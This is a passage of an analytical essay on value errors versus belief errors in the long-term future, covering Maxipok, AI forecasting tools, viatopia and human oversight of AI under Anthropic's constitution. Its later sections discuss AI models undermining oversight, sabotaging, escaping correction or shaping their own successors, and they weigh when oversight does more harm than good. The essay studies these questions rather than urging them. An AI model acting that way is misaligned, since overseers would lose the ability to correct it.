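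Nobody has good estimates of these effects. According to *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his focus on flourishing is that it is much less clear how to improve it. So even if value errors are the bigger problem, it could make sense to spend less of the next million pounds on them.

### Which losses count

The calculation treats every permanent loss as equally bad. Bostrom's "Maxipok" principle similarly divides outcomes into good and bad. Bostrom advises people who want to do good impartially to maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* argues that this makes sense only if nearly all possible futures are either excellent or about as bad as extinction. If different groups end up controlling different star systems, for example, the future could have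 almost any value in between.

Suppose that a permanent loss destroys all of the future's value if a belief error was involved, but only 40% of it if a value error acted alone. Given the chances in the table, the expected loss is 0.2 of the future's value. Removing value errors now saves 0.12 and removing belief errors saves 0.14, so the ranking changes again. Someone who counts only existential catastrophes would leave out the 40% losses and conclude that removing belief errors helps twice as much as removing value errors.

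Forethought proposes a wider category of "grand challenges", in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. The category would include rules for dividing up space and the first laws on digital beings, even if no choice about them could be as bad as extinction.

One reader of *Against Maxipok* thought the main problem was instead the assumption that people know how to reduce existential risk at all. Someone who fears AI could try to slow its development, or keep developing it in the hope of making it safe before less careful people build it. People who agree completely about what a good future would be can disagree about which option is safer, so they need better beliefs before their values can help much.

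### Tools for forecasting and public reasoning

AI tools that estimate probabilities, check claims and summarise evidence are an obvious remedy for belief errors. An accurate tool would prevent the mistake made by the society that was almost sure its digital workers felt nothing, but not the mistake made by the one that cared too little about their suffering.

Such tools might also expose some value errors. A public record of a governor's past claims would show that he made a new excuse each time the last one was refuted. But the governor could use the same tools to plan his harvest or his propaganda, and better information makes some people with bad aims more dangerous.

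Their main weakness is that people can test them only on questions with known answers. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 for something that happens scores 0.04, and lower is better. A tool could score very well on harvests and elections without giving people much reason to trust it about consciousness or the far future. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes a danger of "epistemic misalignment", in which powerful tools lead people away from the truth on such questions and nobody notices.

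It also warns of "trust lock-in", in which many people come to rely on tools that do not deserve it. In a related piece, Forethought mentions that early tools may have an advantage because they came first. Suppose the first popular tool is right about 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and a later one is right about 95% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on about 23% of questions, and the later tool is right in 19 of every 23 disagreements. But users who judge a new tool by whether it agrees with the one they trust will think the new tool is wrong almost a quarter of the time, and would prefer a copy of the old one.

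They could avoid this by scoring every tool against what actually happens, though this works only for questions that events can answer. Anthropic recommends a similar standard in its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants its AI models to have. Anthropic suggests that relying on an encyclopedia is healthy if your trust in it depends on whether it is reliable.

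Waiting for better tools is also risky. Forethought thinks the order in which AI abilities arrive may matter a great deal, and that people should therefore invest in these tools early instead of waiting until they are cheap. Meanwhile, other uses of AI may be making the problem worse. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Epistemic Risks* that AI threatens humanity's collective ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well. Investing early is therefore sensible, but it also makes people more likely to settle on a tool before anyone knows how to judge it.

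### The long reflection and viatopia

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have promoted a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from disaster and debates what the best society would be. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill describes the more general idea of a viatopia, a state of society that is on course for a nearly ideal future, whatever that future turns out to be. He compares this to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before choosing a direction.

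MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it. But earlier generations' ideal societies often look terrible to their descendants, so a successful utopian would risk making his own value errors permanent. Others prefer to solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which the philosopher Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering". MacAskill thinks this gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together, as he expects during the transition to superintelligence.

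His provisional list of what a viatopia needs addresses both wrong beliefs and wrong values. Scientific knowledge, wealth, the ability to avoid war and very low levels of catastrophic risk would give people the time and means to correct false beliefs. To correct wrong values, he suggests keeping many futures possible, helping people reflect on what they want, and arranging public debate so that better arguments win over time.

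Dai doubts that anyone knows how to arrange such a debate, because people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. Dai also thinks that most people lack the mental capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values, and that AI may not help enough. Many people adopt moral views partly to gain status, and since nobody wants to admit this, they rarely discuss it. Dai thinks a solution would probably require a breakthrough in metaphilosophy (the study of how to do philosophy well) convincing enough for everyone to accept.

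Requiring a theory of argument that everyone accepts may be asking too much. A town can protect free speech and hold elections without one. In an interview for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and Dai discussed whether a good future needs philosophical agreement or if well-designed institutions would be enough. Institutions could at least let groups with different values make deals that save part of what each cares about.

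One reader suggested that markets might be a viatopia if governments prevented monopolies and taxed harmful activities. Another replied that economic theory shows only that ideal markets reach a point where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, which would still be true if one person had almost everything. The first reader agreed that redistribution would be important to the plan. Markets also respond only to those with something to spend, so digital workers who owned nothing would have no influence on them.

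A debate has a similar blind spot. MacAskill observes that much moral progress happened because excluded groups, such as women and enslaved people, argued for themselves. Progress has been slower for animals and future generations, who cannot do so. A long reflection could include every citizen and still overlook beings who cannot complain or whose designers made them content.

How long people should reflect depends partly on metaethics. One reader of MacAskill's essay on moral error guessed, as an illustration, that a century of reflection might have a 90% chance of avoiding a massive moral error if antirealism is true, but only 40% if realism is, since the moral truth may be harder to find than one's own considered preferences. Suppose that realism is true, that another thousand years of reflection would raise the 40% to 50%, and that a massive error, like extinction, would destroy all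 value. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% per century, waiting raises the expected value from 0.40 to about 0.495. At 2% per century, waiting raises it only to 0.409, and at 3% it lowers it to 0.369. So a society that wants time to correct its values must first reduce its risk of extinction, which depends largely on getting the facts right.

This calculation leaves out anyone who suffers while the reflection continues. MacAskill asks whether to accelerate AI to cure diseases sooner or to slow down and become wiser first. People who die in the meantime of a disease that AI could have cured will not benefit from that wisdom.

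A viatopia could also make mistakes permanent. MacAskill wants its institutions to be stable enough that they "cannot be easily overturned". That stability would protect the reflection from a dictator, but it would also protect any mistake in the viatopia's design, such as a rule that gave digital beings no voice. A temporary authority might also become permanent. *Against Maxipok* describes a dictator who gains power for ten years, uses that time to find ways of staying for another twenty, and then uses AI to rule forever.

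Forethought suggests adding reauthorisation clauses to major treaties, so that they lapse unless renewed. This makes it harder for a bad arrangement to continue by default, but each renewal also gives opponents of a good arrangement a chance to end it. Someone also eventually has to decide that reflection on values is over. MacAskill worries about a generation that fixes its values too early, but also about a society that lets its norms keep changing when it should have kept something close to today's. People living through such changes may find it hard to tell whether their norms are improving or just drifting.

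### Making AI wiser before irreversible decisions

If most people are bad at reflecting, AI systems could perhaps do much of it for them. Some AI safety researchers have considered a rule that AI systems should become wiser before they do anything irreversible in an unfamiliar domain. The rule could help with both errors, since a wiser adviser might notice both a false assumption about the workers' minds and a moral argument its users had missed.

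Critics reply that an AI system has to start with some idea of wisdom, which will shape its conclusions. For example, two copies of an extremely capable AI might disagree about their principles of reasoning just before making a permanent decision. One defends the principles by citing their record of accurate predictions. The other asks why success on those questions is a reason to trust the principles on this one. They hand the problem to more copies, which start with the same principles and have the same disagreement. They then consult their developers' old notes to work out what the developers would have thought after ideal reflection, which requires them to decide first what counts as ideal.

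Nobody can check the answers to questions about wisdom concepts. An AI system may be honest, excellent at science and content to let humans stay in charge, yet start with attitudes to philosophy that its makers would reject on reflection. Suppose it is slightly too quick to dismiss moral arguments as sentimental. When it designs a successor, it may choose one that dismisses them even more quickly, and it would consider each new generation wiser than the last.

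Dai expects AI to be weaker in philosophy and long-term strategy than in mathematics or coding, because developers train it with large amounts of data and fast feedback, and philosophy and strategy have little of either. AI could make philosophy worse if it became very good at producing plausible but mistaken arguments. But Dai also says that AI might speed up philosophy more than science, because philosophers don't have to wait for experiments. Dai is unsure what follows from this.

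AI systems should be compared with the people who would otherwise decide. Another contributor to this debate thinks that current Claude models already have better philosophical reasoning and starting values than several powerful people and the general public, and that it would be best to hand philosophical thinking over to AI. Dai replied by asking whether different AI systems would give different people different answers. If so, a ruler could consult whichever system agreed with him.

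Using human minds instead would not avoid the problem of starting points. Even if engineers could run huge numbers of copies, someone would have to choose which people to copy, and there may be no objective test of who is wise.

Developers could study these questions before they hand anything over, but that takes time, so Dai wants to pause AI development now. Another researcher would prefer to pause later, when AI can help with the work, and guesses that a later pause could be ten times as useful. Dai answers that there could be more than one pause, and that an early one would build the institutions and the trustworthy AI needed to make a later one work. They disagree partly about a factual question, which is how long governments would be willing to pause. If governments will tolerate only one short pause, taking it early could waste it. But if later systems are good at everything except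 philosophy, waiting for their help will gain very little.

Handing over a decision becomes a lock-in if nobody can take the decision back. An adviser whose starting attitudes are wrong does limited damage if people can replace it. But it could make those attitudes permanent if it controls its own successors or if people have stopped questioning it.

### Human oversight of AI

Human oversight lets people stop, correct or retrain an AI system without first deciding whether its values or its beliefs are wrong. Anthropic's constitution justifies oversight in this way, warning that training may give a model "mistaken beliefs or flawed values" without the model being aware of it. In its announcement of the document, Anthropic explains that it ranks safety above ethics for this reason, not because safety ultimately matters more. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during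 the current period of AI development. A model may still object openly or refuse to take part in something it finds abhorrent, but it should not lie, sabotage its work or escape to prevent correction.

The constitution's main argument compares four cases.

| | The model accepts oversight | The model may undermine oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Good values | Very little is lost | Catastrophe may not happen, but only through luck |
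| Bad values | People can prevent disasters | The result could be catastrophic |

The table mentions only values, but the argument applies to beliefs too. A model with good values might release an engineered organism because it wrongly thinks the organism is harmless, and an overseer could stop the release. The constitution gives several reasons to expect mistaken beliefs. For example, a model that finds apparent evidence of fraud may not know the innocent explanation, may have no way to check, and may have been tricked. Since many copies of a model run at once, the same mistake can occur in many places. Anthropic therefore prefers models to raise concerns or decline a task rather than take drastic action alone.

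Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is about to cause a loss of 100, whether from a false belief or bad values. If overseers would stop it 80% of the time, oversight saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4. If the delay loses 1 each time the model is right, the average loss is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, so oversight is still well worth having. But overseers also sometimes overrule a model that is right. If each of these mistakes causes a loss of 100, and they happen in more than about 3% of the cases where the model is right, oversight does more harm than good.

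Overseers are also less useful if they share the model's error. If the model learned its false belief from people like them, they might stop only 20% of the disasters. Oversight then saves 1, which barely makes up for the delay. In Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, the people running the exercises wrongly believed that the models had no internet access, so they did not know that a firm prohibition was needed.

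The moral status of AI systems is an especially awkward case because overseers benefit from concluding that the systems have none. Anthropic writes that it is deeply uncertain about Claude's moral status, and that the expense of improving a being's welfare can influence whether people think the being matters. If Claude can suffer and its overseers wrongly conclude that it cannot, a model that accepts their correction would leave the mistake in place.

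Oversight also leaves power with the overseers. As the constitution notes, an AI that always submitted would be only as good as the people in charge of it. Under the constitution, Claude is meant to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic, and it owes no cooperation to anyone who steals the model. But Anthropic's official processes have the final say when legitimate authorities disagree about safety. In *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Nossel calls the document "heartening, earnest and deeply alarming" and argues for adding rights and outside oversight. Outside oversight would help most with an error that everyone inside the company shared.

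Anthropic intends to give its models more autonomy as people learn how far to trust them. But it also wants Claude to value safety for its own sake, so that the model stays safe even if it rejects the argument for safety. This is a sensible precaution against clever but mistaken reasoning, though it creates a value that could remain after the reason for it has gone, like the villagers' ban on shellfish. Unlike the villagers, a model that accepts correction will let people remove the value later by retraining the model. The value becomes a harmful lock-in if the people who can retrain the model have stopped asking whether they still need it, or have come to prefer an obedient AI for their own purposes.
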